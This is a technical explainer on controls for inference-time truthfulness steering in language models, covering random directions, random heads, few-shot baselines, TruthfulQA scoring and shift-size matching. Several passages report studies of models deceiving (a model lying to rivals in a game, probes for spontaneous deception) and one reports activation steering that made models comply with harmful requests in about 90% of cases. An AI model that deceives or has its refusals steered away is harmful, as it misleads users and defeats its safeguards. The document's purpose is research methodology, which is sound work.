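# Random heads, random directions and few-shot prompts as controls for truthfulness steering in language models

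## Truthfulness steering and the three comparisons that test it

Truthfulness steering is a way to make a language model give fewer false answers without retraining it. An experimenter computes a vector from examples of true and false answers, then adds it to the model's internal activations while the model generates text. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version in *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI). ITI adds vectors at a few dozen attention heads, which are small parallel units inside the model. It raised the score of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a standard truthfulness test.

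A result like that does not by itself show that truth has its own direction in the activations or its own place among the heads. A large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes, and some of those changes happen to score well. Experimenters therefore run controls. They push along a random direction, apply the same procedure to random heads, or replace the push with a few example answers in the prompt. Building or judging these controls takes some knowledge of what ITI adds, where it adds it and how the test is scored.

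### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers added.

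Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. A head collects information from earlier tokens into a short vector, multiplies that vector by its own output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream. This step is usually described as joining all the head vectors end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that the two calculations are equivalent. An experimenter can therefore steer a single head by adding a vector to its output, leaving the other heads in that layer unchanged.

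In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the ITI experiment on Alpaca-7B. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024. Each head outputs 128 numbers, and the residual stream is 4,096 wide. LLaMA-7B, the Meta model Alpaca is based on, has the same layout.

### TruthfulQA and its scores

The test behind these figures is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. A model that has learned to imitate human text tends to repeat the misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They tested a first batch of questions on that model, discarded the ones it consistently got right,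 and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to all 817 questions gets a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also mark whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. ITI experiments usually combine the two marks as True\*Info, the truthfulness rate multiplied by the informativeness rate.

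True\*Info multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative answers, so it can differ from the share of answers that are both. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested gave 58% true answers. 21% of its answers were true and informative, and 42% were false and informative, so 63% were informative overall. The product of 0.58 and 0.63 is about 37%, well above the 21% that were both true and informative, because so many of the true answers were evasive. A steering method that makes a model more evasive can therefore look better on True\*Info than it would if only true and informative answers were counted.

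Human marking is expensive, so most experiments use GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned to label answers true or false. Its labels matched those of human markers in 90 to 96% of cases. A similar model is used to label informativeness.

MC1, the main multiple-choice score, is the share of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to any of the false ones. Each question has one true answer and several false ones, and the model doesn't generate any text. Implementations differ. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a worked example for the company's steering toolkit, divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens so that short answers get no advantage. MC1 results can also differ from what the model writes. Wang and Veitch point out that a model may rank the true answer above the false one while giving both a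 low probability, and then write something else.

KL divergence measures how far the shift has moved the model from its original behaviour. For two next-token distributions $p$ and $q$, one with the shift and one without,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the shift changes nothing. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the value, so a write-up should state which distribution does the weighting. KL divergence has no bearing on whether the change was for the better. Its use is in comparing two interventions that disturb the model equally.

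### The gap between probes and answers

A probe is a linear classifier that takes one head's output and predicts whether the answer the model has just processed is true or false. Li and colleagues' best probe on LLaMA-7B was 83.3% accurate, but the model's own answers were only about 30% accurate, according to a forum summary of *Inference-Time Intervention*. This gap motivated ITI. Li and colleagues suggested that a model may represent internally how likely a statement is to be true, even while it produces falsehoods. If so, pushing the activations towards the "true" side might make the model use that information in its answers.

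The two percentages are less comparable than they look. The probe classifies an answer that someone else wrote, while the model has to produce one. A probe can also score above 50% without detecting truth. The training data in IBM's example contain 2,539 true and 3,252 false answers, so a classifier that always outputs "false" scores 56%. Style can raise the score further. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as negation, hedging and length, using the newer two-answer version of TruthfulQA. It separated true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. The 83.3% figure is also slightly inflated because it comes from the best of 1,024 heads; IBM's run on the same model peaked at 79.7%. The probes still score above these baselines, but it is unclear how much of the difference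 reflects truth.

### How ITI works

The procedure has six steps.

1. Join each question to each of its reference answers, true and false, and run the text through the model. At the last token, record the output of every head. (Wang and Veitch add an unrelated question after the answer and record at the end of that.)
2. Train one probe per head on these recordings. For LLaMA-7B that means 1,024 logistic regressions, each on 128 numbers.
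3. Rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on examples held back from training, and keep the top $K$. The usual setting for LLaMA-7B is $K=48$; Wang and Veitch used 16.
4. For each head kept, compute the truthful direction $\theta$. The version that worked best is the mass mean shift: the average output on true answers minus the average output on false ones, scaled to length one.
5. Project the head's recorded outputs onto $\theta$ and take their standard deviation, $\sigma$. Some heads vary much more than others, and $\sigma$ puts them on a common scale.
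6. While the model writes, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output at every token. The strength $\alpha$ is the same for all heads, and the usual value for LLaMA-7B is 15.

In symbols, let $a_l^h$ be the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, with averages $\mu_+$ on true answers and $\mu_-$ on false ones. Then

$$\theta_l^h=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+-\mu_-\rVert},\qquad \sigma_l^h=\mathrm{std}\,\langle a_l^h,\theta_l^h\rangle .$$

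Write $x_l$ for the residual stream entering the layer and $W_l^h$ for the head's output matrix. Leaving out the feed-forward block that follows attention in each layer, the steered update is

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_l^h\left(a_l^h+\alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right),$$

where the added term is zero for every head outside the top $K$. Because $W_l^h$ is a plain matrix multiplication, the sum splits in two:

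$$x_{l+1}=\underbrace{x_l+\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_l^h a_l^h}_{\text{ordinary update}}+\underbrace{\alpha\sum_{h\in\text{top }K}W_l^h\sigma_l^h\theta_l^h}_{b_l}.$$

Once the experimenter has fixed the heads, the directions and the strength, ITI adds the same vector $b_l$ at layer $l$ for every question and every token the model writes. One could therefore store these vectors in the model as ordinary bias terms. Any difference in effect between questions comes from how the later layers respond. The experimenter uses the probes only to rank the heads, so they play no part at this stage.

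Setting $\alpha=15$ shifts each chosen head's output fifteen standard deviations along that head's direction, far outside the range of its recorded outputs. A shift that large might change a model's answers for reasons that have little to do with truth.

In IBM's example, steering 48 heads with $\alpha=15$ raised MC1 on LLaMA-7B from 27.5% to 34.0%. This gain is easy to misjudge because the example held back only 20 questions and then scored all 817, so almost every scored question had already supplied labels for the probes and directions. The average also combines large gains and losses. MC1 rose from 27% to 73% on superstitions but fell from 47% to 7% on questions that invite confusion between places.

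ITI was developed in 2023 on models that are small by present standards, and it is now used mainly as a baseline for newer techniques. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) applied it to mathematics problems on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-12B, using directions that separate problems the model solves from those it fails. Across the three models and three benchmarks, ITI raised accuracy in one of nine cases and lowered it in the other eight. These results are a reason not to assume that findings from LLaMA-7B carry over to newer models, though they don't show how well ITI works for truthfulness, its original target.

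### Three claims and their controls

The random-direction control tests whether a rise in True\*Info in a sound experiment depends on the direction of the shift. It keeps the same heads but replaces each $\theta$ with a randomly drawn direction. If the model improved because the shift ran from "false" towards "true", an equally large shift in another direction should not produce the same improvement. The rival explanation is that any strong disturbance makes the model hesitant or terse, which could raise the score because TruthfulQA gives credit for declining to answer. Li and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in their original paper.

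If steering 48 of a model's 1,024 heads makes it more truthful, those heads may hold or control truthfulness. The random-head control tests this localization claim by choosing heads at random and repeating the rest of the procedure on them, including computing a new direction and standard deviation for each. People often take the result for granted. In its example, IBM says that steering less informative heads would essentially just introduce noise, but does not test this. The test matters because, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of where models store facts, explains, a successful edit at a chosen location does not show whether that location was necessary for the effect, or even the best one available.

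A few-shot prompt is the control for the practical claim that the shift achieves something a prompt would not. It places several example questions with truthful answers before the real question and does not edit the activations directly. ITI needs labelled answers to compute its directions, so it is fair to ask what some of those answers would have achieved in the prompt. Li and colleagues also made this comparison. The same doubt applies to newer methods. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with a range of steering methods on three models, and prompting beat every steering method at instruction following.

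Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that have seen none of its questions, and they suspected that few-shot scores would overstate truthfulness in real use. ITI's scores may overstate it too when its directions come from TruthfulQA answers.

The prompting comparison is also independent of the other two. A shift could work only with the right direction at the right heads and still do no better than a good prompt, or it could beat every prompt but work just as well at random heads. The few-shot control matters most to someone who wants a more truthful model, while the random directions and random heads are needed to support claims about the model's internals.

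### The two-by-two grid

Direction and heads are separate choices, so an experimenter can vary them separately. Doing so gives four conditions, to set against the unsteered model.

| | Truthful direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads chosen by probe accuracy** | ITI itself. A gain here, with no other cell to compare, fits almost any explanation. | Random-direction control. A gain as large as ITI's would mean that the direction does not matter at these heads. |
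| **Heads drawn at random** | Random-head control. A gain as large as ITI's would mean that ranking heads by probe accuracy adds nothing. | Neither choice informed by the labels. A gain would mean that a disturbance of this size raises the score by itself. |

The cells are most useful in combination. Let $S$ be the score, with subscripts $c$ or $d$ for chosen or randomly drawn heads and $t$ or $r$ for the truthful or a random direction. The benefit of the truthful direction at the chosen heads is $S_{ct}-S_{cr}$, and its benefit at random heads is $S_{dt}-S_{dr}$. Their difference,

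$$(S_{ct}-S_{cr})-(S_{dt}-S_{dr}),$$

measures how far the direction depends on the place. If both benefits are large and the difference is near zero, truthfulness has usable directions all over the model and the chosen heads are nothing special. If the difference is large and positive, the direction helps mainly at the chosen heads, which is what a believer in localization would predict. All four scores might also sit equally far above the unsteered model, in which case neither the direction nor the heads explain the gain.

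Experimenters tend to leave out the combination of random heads and random directions. Dutta and colleagues tested the other three combinations on 500 mathematics problems, choosing eight heads by their predicted effect on the model's output instead of by probe accuracy. The unsteered model solved 40.8% of the problems. The chosen heads with the computed direction reached 45.0%, random heads with the computed direction 41.1%, and the chosen heads with a random direction 39.7%. The choice of heads and the choice of direction both seem to matter, though the differences are only a few points. The random direction slightly lowered accuracy at the chosen heads, but without the fourth combination we cannot tell whether random directions lower accuracy at all heads or only at those with a strong influence on the output.

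A stricter version of the random-head control draws its heads from the same layers as the selected ones, in case depth alone explains the effect. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception in reasoning models, includes both versions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, intervening at selected heads made sentences that commit the model to deceiving 57.6% less likely. A shuffled direction reduced their likelihood by 6.3%, random heads by 10.4%, and random heads from matching layers by 12.4%, so depth explains very little of the effect in that case.

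For ITI, the random-head cell is the hardest to interpret because the rows and columns of the grid are not fully independent. Probe accuracy and the truthful direction both come from the same recorded activations, and Wang and Veitch observe that the computed direction may be mostly noise at a head where the probe does badly. Drawing heads at random can therefore both change where the edit is made and worsen the vector, so a low score could mean a poor vector at a usable head. To address this, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find at each set of heads instead of computing the vector from averages.

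## Replacing the truthful direction with a random one

The random-direction control costs little, because the experimenter already has the chosen heads and their recorded activations and needs no further labels.

### Drawing a direction for each head

To draw a random direction $u_l^h$ for a head in LLaMA-7B, sample 128 independent values from a standard normal distribution, one for each number in the head's output, and divide the resulting vector by its length:

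$$u_l^h=\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g\sim\mathcal N(0,I_{128}).$$

Drawing each number from a normal distribution makes every direction equally likely. Sampling each number evenly between −1 and 1 would favour directions that point towards the corners of a cube.

Each of the 48 heads gets its own random direction $u_l^h$. The rest of the procedure follows ITI, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is measured again along $u_l^h$. Reusing the value from the truthful direction would not copy ITI exactly, since a head's outputs may spread much further along one direction than another. The random directions stay fixed for the whole evaluation, because fresh draws at each token would partly cancel over the length of an answer.

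The strength $\alpha$ also needs a separate search for the random direction. If the experimenter reuses the value tuned for the truthful direction, the random direction may do worse only because $\alpha$ was not tuned for it.

### The comparison on LLaMA-7B

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues compared a random direction with three they computed from TruthfulQA answers, and searched for the best strength for each direction separately. They used two-fold cross-validation, so the heads and directions used for each half of the questions came from the other half.

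| Direction | Best $\alpha$ | True\*Info (%) | True (%) | MC1 (%) | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 2.16 | 0.00 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.2 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Probe direction | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Mass mean shift | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 2.41 | 0.27 |

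Contrast-consistent search finds a direction from pairs of answers without using labels for which answer is true. Li and colleagues used labels only to decide which end of the direction to call "true". The probe direction is the weight vector of the head's probe. Cross-entropy is the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text, so a rise means the shift has damaged the model's general language modelling.

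The random shift raised True\*Info by 0.7 points and the mass mean shift raised it by 11.8. The random shift produced about 6 more true answers out of 817, and the mass mean shift produced about 110 more. The informativeness rate, which is True\*Info divided by the truth rate, was about 96.5% with no shift, 96.6% with the random shift and 93.8% with the mass mean shift. So the random shift did not make the model more evasive, and there is no sign here that disturbing the model raises the score merely by making it hesitate. But the random shift also disturbed the model far less, with a KL divergence of 0.02 compared with 0.27 for the mass mean shift, so a random shift that disturbed it equally might have had a larger effect.

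### Run-to-run spread

Li and colleagues report the standard deviation of True\*Info over five runs without units, as 0.0041 for the random direction, 0.0109 for the probe direction and 0.0495 for the mass mean shift. These are almost certainly fractions, which makes them 0.4, 1.1 and 5.0 percentage points. In one run whose answers they print, 54.5% of the answers were true, more than nine points above the average in the table. That gap would be very hard to explain if runs typically differed by a twentieth of a point.

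They describe the results as quite stable across random seeds. That is accurate for the random direction but overstates the stability of ITI. The gap between the two is 11.1 points, and the standard deviation of the difference between one run of each is about 5.0, so a single pair of runs could easily show a gap between 1 and 21 points. If the scores in the table are averages over the same five runs, the standard error of the gap is about $5.0/\sqrt5=2.2$ points, and a 95% interval, widened to allow for so few runs, goes from about 5 to 17 points. The direction clearly matters in this experiment, but the size of its effect is much less certain.

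MC1 varies less between runs. The mass mean shift beat the random direction by only 3.0 points on it, but that is six times the standard deviation of a single-run difference, which is about 0.5. With only one run, MC1 would therefore show more clearly whether the direction matters, although it does not measure what the model writes.

The random direction's 0.7-point gain may be real, since its standard error is about 0.2, but part of it could come from picking the best of several steering strengths.

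Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Forest*, reran the comparison on the same model, averaging over four runs. The model scored 29.6% on True\*Info without steering, 30.5% with a random direction, 34.1% with the probe direction and 42.1% with the mass mean shift. The standard deviation was again small for the random direction (0.2 points) and large for the mass mean shift (6.3 points). These scores reproduce the earlier result, though on one model and one test.

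ITI records a head's output at the end of a complete answer, whereas Chen and colleagues' own method cuts each answer off at a random point and records there. A mean difference computed from these recordings reached 63.2%, 21 points above the ordinary mass mean shift, with a KL divergence of 0.36 against 0.28. The gain is hard to attribute to such a small increase in disturbance alone. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the direction, because the new recordings also changed which heads were chosen, and only about 40% of the top 48 were the same. The steered model was also more evasive, with an informativeness rate of about 82%.

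### Why a random direction has so little effect

In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen independently are nearly at right angles. Take the truthful direction $\theta$ at one head and a random direction $u$. Rotating the space does not change how $u$ is distributed, so let $\theta$ lie along the first axis. The cosine between them is then just the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of all 128 coordinates add up to one, and on average they are equal, so

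$$\mathbb E\,\langle u,\theta\rangle^2=\frac{1}{128},\qquad \text{typical size of }\langle u,\theta\rangle\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{128}}\approx 0.09.$$

If a typical head's outputs spread equally along the random and truthful directions, a random shift of 20 standard deviations therefore moves them a little under two standard deviations along the truthful direction, and half the time that movement is towards "false".

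These accidental components largely cancel when the experimenter shifts 48 heads at once. In ITI, each head contributes one unit along its own truthful direction, for a total of 48. With random directions, the total averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{48/128}\approx0.61$, about 1/78 of ITI's total. If True\*Info rose in proportion to this total and all heads counted equally, a typical random draw would move it up or down by about 0.15 points, compared with ITI's 11.8.

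Each head may represent truthfulness along more than one direction. Li and colleagues trained a second probe at right angles to the first, and it still beat chance, so they described truth as lying in a subspace. A random vector typically overlaps more with a subspace than with a single line. If ten of a head's 128 dimensions mattered, the vector's projection onto them would typically be about 28% of its length. But the random vectors at different heads would still point in unrelated directions, so most of their effects would still cancel.

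Random vectors are even closer to right angles in the residual stream, which is wider than a head's output. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, prove a limit on how often a random unit vector $u$ in $d$ dimensions comes close to a fixed concept vector $\lambda$ of length one:

$$\Pr\big(|\langle u,\lambda\rangle|>\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2}.$$

In a residual stream 4,096 wide, a random direction has a cosine below 0.05 with the truthful direction with at least about 99% probability. For a single head with 128 dimensions, the bound at the same probability is about 0.28. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of when models decline to answer, found cosines of about $0\pm0.02$ between random directions and the direction it computed in Qwen3-4B. This fits the theory, since $1/\sqrt d$ is also about 0.02 for that model.

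This concerns only the part of the random shift that lies along the truthful direction. At a typical head, the part at right angles to that direction has more than 99% of the vector's length and can change the text in other ways. Li and colleagues found that this part barely affected LLaMA-7B. They took this robustness as the intuition behind ITI, reasoning that disturbing individual heads does little harm to fluency or knowledge, while a coordinated shift across many heads can change a broader tendency such as telling the truth.

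In other models and interventions, a random direction can have a larger effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), an experiment on steering stories towards or away from social events, a random direction lowered the measured rate of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The computed direction still had a much larger effect. At the lower strength, pushing towards social events gave a rate 23.7 points above the random condition, and pushing away gave one 17.8 points below it. Relative to the unsteered model, these effects were about +17 and −24 points, so the choice of baseline changes which push looks stronger. The experiment used only one random direction, and another might have changed the rate differently.

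### The best classifier is a poor steering direction

Steering along the probe direction raised True\*Info by 4.3 points, little more than a third of the gain from the mass mean shift, even though that direction best separates true answers from false ones.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two elongated Gaussian clouds of points. The best straight line between the clouds classifies 82.5% of points correctly, but it is not perpendicular to the line that joins their centres. A classifier gives less weight to a direction in which both clouds are widely spread, even if their averages are far apart there. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best classifying direction is

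$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

Suppose that true and false answers differ on average by 3 units on a first axis, where each class has a standard deviation of 3, and by 1 unit on a second axis, where the standard deviation is 1. The mean difference is $(3,1)$, while $w$ is proportional to $(1/3,1)$. Shifting the average false answer by the mean difference takes it exactly to the average true answer. A shift of the same length along $w$ moves it 1 unit on the first axis, which is too little, and 3 units on the second, which is too much, so it ends up away from where true answers usually lie.

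The two directions coincide when the spread is the same in every direction, as Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*. They also tested how well the mean difference and a covariance-adjusted direction like $w$ make models comply with harmful requests. When they added each vector at every token, the mean difference succeeded on 94% of requests in Qwen2.5-7B and 92% in Gemma-2-27B, while the adjusted direction succeeded on 89% and 68%. They attribute the gap to noise, because estimating a covariance takes many examples and they had only 256 prompts for thousands of dimensions. Noise is a weaker explanation for ITI, where each probe had well over 2,000 training answers for 128 weights.

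The size of the shift may explain some of the difference in ITI. Training a classifier favors directions with little spread, so $\sigma$ tends to be smaller along the probe direction and the same $\alpha$ produces a shorter shift. But Li and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ separately for each direction, so they could have chosen a larger shift along the probe direction if that had scored better. They also report that large shifts did less harm along the mass mean shift direction.

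They suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not cause truthful text. A probe can use any feature that differs between true and false answers, whether or not later layers use it to produce words. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) supports this with results from larger models, mainly Llama-3.3-70B. Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five kinds, from definitions to ethics. They found directions that separated true from false across all their domains, then removed those directions and found others that worked only within one domain. Steering along the narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general ones slightly reduced this relative confidence. If this holds elsewhere, the direction that best separates true from false across domains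 may be a bad choice for ITI.

Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to where a useful steering vector will come from. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B in scenarios that gave it a reason to deceive. At the last token of the prompt, a probe predicted whether the coming response would be deceptive with 53% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Yet directions computed at that token steered the model better than directions computed from the response, where probes reached 93%.

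Even when a probe is highly accurate, it can also be unclear what it has learned. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu had models play a game that required them to report a secret bit correctly to an ally and reverse it for a rival. For allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either. When Jayabahu applied such a probe to rival cases in a Gemma model that always deceived rivals, it ranked almost all of them backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of case ranked them perfectly. It would be equally unclear what a steering vector taken from the first probe represents. The game is artificial and states the bit in the prompt, but many probes trained on ordinary question sets face the same ambiguity whenever two properties always occur together.

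There is also some causal evidence for the mean difference outside ITI. Marks and Tegmark (2024) computed one from simple true and false statements and used it to change whether LLaMA-2-13B labelled a statement TRUE or FALSE. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for interpretability experiments, reproduced the result. Adding the vector to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for the two labels (85% in the original), and subtracting it from true statements closed 98% (97% in the original). This effect is much larger than ITI's, but the task is easier because the model only has to label a statement it is given.

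### Later tests on truthfulness and honesty

Dang and colleagues compared a truth vector with a random one when training models to forget hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned each model to shift its internal representation of hazardous text by a fixed vector, which earlier work had usually chosen at random. Their truth vector was the normalised weights of a probe trained on half of the TruthfulQA answers. They also tried the opposite, training the model to remove the part of the representation that lay along the vector. The table gives the average change in TruthfulQA scores, in points. The open-ended scores measure word overlap with reference answers, and the multiple-choice figure averages MC1 with a variant that allows several true answers.

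| Operation | Zephyr-7B, open-ended | Zephyr-7B, multiple choice | Mistral-7B, open-ended | Mistral-7B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add truth vector | +5.3 | +6.6 | +12.7 | +6.6 |
| Add random vector | +2.0 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Remove truth vector | −4.4 | −14.0 | −5.6 | −4.7 |
| Remove random vector | +4.1 | +0.1 | +2.2 | +0.4 |

In the multiple-choice tests, adding the truth vector improved both models' scores and removing it lowered them, while adding or removing the random vector had almost no effect. The open-ended results on Zephyr are weaker evidence for the truth vector, because removing a random vector raised the score by 4.1 points, nearly as much as adding the truth vector did. An experimenter who ran only the "add random vector" condition would have estimated the effect of an arbitrary change at 2 points and thought the truth vector's advantage more secure than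 it was.

A probe direction did well in Dang and colleagues' experiment and poorly in ITI, but the methods are too different to compare the results directly. Dang and colleagues changed the model's weights by training, at a whole layer, while ITI leaves the weights alone and shifts individual heads. The more limited finding that carries over is that, on multiple-choice questions, a vector taken from truth labels had an effect that a random vector did not.

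Luikham's honesty experiment shows why a random direction is needed as a control even when the steering effect looks overwhelming. The experiment steered the model away from fabrication on prompts where its unsteered responses had contained fabrications. A direction computed from instructed deception made 97% of the responses honest, and one computed from spontaneous deception made 86% honest. Six random directions, applied with the same coefficient, made an average of 35% honest. Steering may not explain all of that 35%, because Luikham selected responses that had scored as fabrications once, and if the model samples its words, some would probably come out honest on a second attempt without steering. Random directions are subject to the same selection effect, so they give a fairer baseline than zero. Against that baseline, the two computed directions gained about 62 and 51 percentage points.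 The sample was small, with the percentages corresponding to 28 and 25 out of 29 responses, but Luikham reports that the difference from random steering was large even after allowing for this.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* found no clear systematic change in abstention as steering along a random direction grew stronger, though this control used a single generation run. The finding matters because random steering might raise truthfulness scores by making a model decline to answer.

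Random-direction controls would be especially useful for truthfulness steering on newer models, where the gains are often small. Pham and colleagues' mean-shift method raised True\*Info by at most 2.1 points on Gemma-2-2B and 2.3 points on Llama-3-8B. They scored about 40 questions, so a single answer could change the truth rate by 2.5 points. On Gemma, the truth rate fell from 70.0% to 62.5%, and True\*Info rose only because the answers became more informative. Their TruthfulQA comparison doesn't include a random direction, and a gain of about two points is no larger than the one Dang and colleagues got on Zephyr by adding a random vector.

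## Matching the size and number of the random shifts

Setting the strength $\alpha$ to 20 for both the truthful direction and a random one does not make the two shifts equally large, because ITI measures strength in standard deviations and a head's outputs vary more along some directions than others. The random shift is usually smaller, so part of the truthful direction's advantage may come from the size of its shift. The number of random directions tested also matters, because one may have no effect while another changes the model's behaviour considerably.

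### The length of a shift

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of a head's recorded outputs. Along a direction $v$ of length one, the variance of the outputs is $v^\top\Sigma v$, so ITI's shift has length

$$\alpha\,\sigma_v=\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}.$$

If $u$ is equally likely to point anywhere in $d$ dimensions, the average of $uu^\top$ is $I/d$, and therefore

$$\mathbb E\,[u^\top\Sigma u]=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}.$$

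The trace is the sum of the variances of the head's $d$ numbers, so the expected variance along a random direction is the average of those variances.

The truthful direction usually has more variance than this. ITI computes $\sigma$ from true and false answers together, so the gap between their averages adds to the spread. If a share $p$ of the answers are true and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the two groups,

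$$\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta=\theta^\top\Sigma_W\theta+p(1-p)\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert^2 .$$

The direction $\theta$ runs from one average to the other, so the whole gap between them lies along it. A random direction in $d$ dimensions captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the squared gap.

Suppose a head with 128 outputs has a standard deviation of 2 along eight directions at right angles to each other, and 0.4 along the other 120. If the truthful direction is one of the eight, then $\sigma=2$ and a shift with $\alpha=20$ has length 40. For a random direction, the expected variance is

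$$\frac{8\times 4+120\times 0.16}{128}=0.4,$$

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.63 and a shift of length 12.6. The truthful shift is more than three times as long at the same $\alpha$. To match its length, the random shift would need $\alpha\approx63$.

### The mismatch in KL divergence

*Inference-Time Intervention* reports KL divergences on LLaMA-7B of 0.02 for the random shift and 0.27 for the mass mean shift, although both used $\alpha=20$.

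An approximation used by Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, a protocol for auditing steering experiments, converts this gap into a length. For a small shift of length $c$ along $v$,

$$D\approx\tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F v,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's next-token probabilities are to a small movement in each direction. There is no term in $c$ alone, because the divergence is zero without a shift and can never be negative. It therefore grows with the square of the length. The ratio of 0.27 to 0.02 is 13.5, and its square root is 3.7, so an equal disturbance would take a random shift about 3.7 times longer, or $\alpha\approx73$. Rounding in the published figures means the factor could be anywhere from 3.3 to 4.3.

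The approximation could fail for a shift as large as 73 standard deviations. Results from Luikham's honesty experiment on Llama-3.1-70B suggest that it holds reasonably well over a threefold range of strengths. With random directions at coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the midpoint of the rise in prediction loss on Wikipedia text across the six directions was in the ratio 1 : 4.1 : 9.8, close to the 1 : 4 : 9 that the square law predicts. Negative coefficients gave a somewhat steeper ratio of 1 : 4.9 : 12.5. Loss is not quite the same as KL divergence, and this is a different model, but the estimate of 3.7 is probably roughly right.

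Li and colleagues searched for the best $\alpha$ separately for each direction, so they could have chosen a stronger random shift if it had worked better, but only if their search included large enough values of $\alpha$. *Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026), a study of steering at selected heads that uses ITI as a baseline, gives ITI's published grid as 5 to 30 in steps of 5. By the square law, a random shift at 30 would have a KL divergence of about 0.045, a sixth of the mass mean shift's.

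The search still provides some evidence. The random shift gained 0.7 points at $\alpha=20$. If that gain grew in proportion to length, it would reach about 2.6 points at equal KL, well short of the mass mean shift's 11.8. If it grew with the square of the length, it would reach about 9 points, which would be a serious problem for ITI. But then $\alpha=30$ should have gained about 1.6 points, and a search on True\*Info would probably have picked it over 20. Such rapid growth therefore looks unlikely, though the gains are small enough that noise could have affected the choice. Running the random direction at $\alpha\approx73$ would resolve this and require one more evaluation.

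### Rules for matching the size

An experimenter can match the random shift to the truthful one in at least four ways. In the table, $\sigma_\theta$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations along the truthful and random directions, and $W$ is the head's output matrix.

| What to match | Strength of the random shift | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | The length of the shift |
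| Length at the head | $\alpha\,\sigma_\theta/\sigma_u$ | How much the output matrix stretches each shift |
| Length in the residual stream | $\alpha\,\sigma_\theta\lVert W\theta\rVert/(\sigma_u\lVert Wu\rVert)$ | How strongly later layers respond |
| KL divergence | Found by search on neutral text | The length of the shift |

Using the same $\alpha$ is the most literal copy of ITI and shows what the same recipe would do with another direction, but it does not separate the effect of direction from that of size. Fixing the random vector's length without reference to the steering vector has the same weakness. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) does this in a test of language inference, where the random vectors had length one whatever the length of the steering vectors. In its test of mathematics problems in 12 languages, the random vectors had the same length as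 the steering vectors, and the steering vectors scored 65.87 against 62.43 for the random ones. Only the mathematics test rules out length as an explanation for any difference in scores.

Tallini and colleagues match the lengths of the shifts after the output matrix, where the shifts enter the residual stream. They add up the lengths of all the shifts under each method and rescale one method's shifts until the totals are equal. They use this rule to compare steering methods, but it would work for a random direction too.

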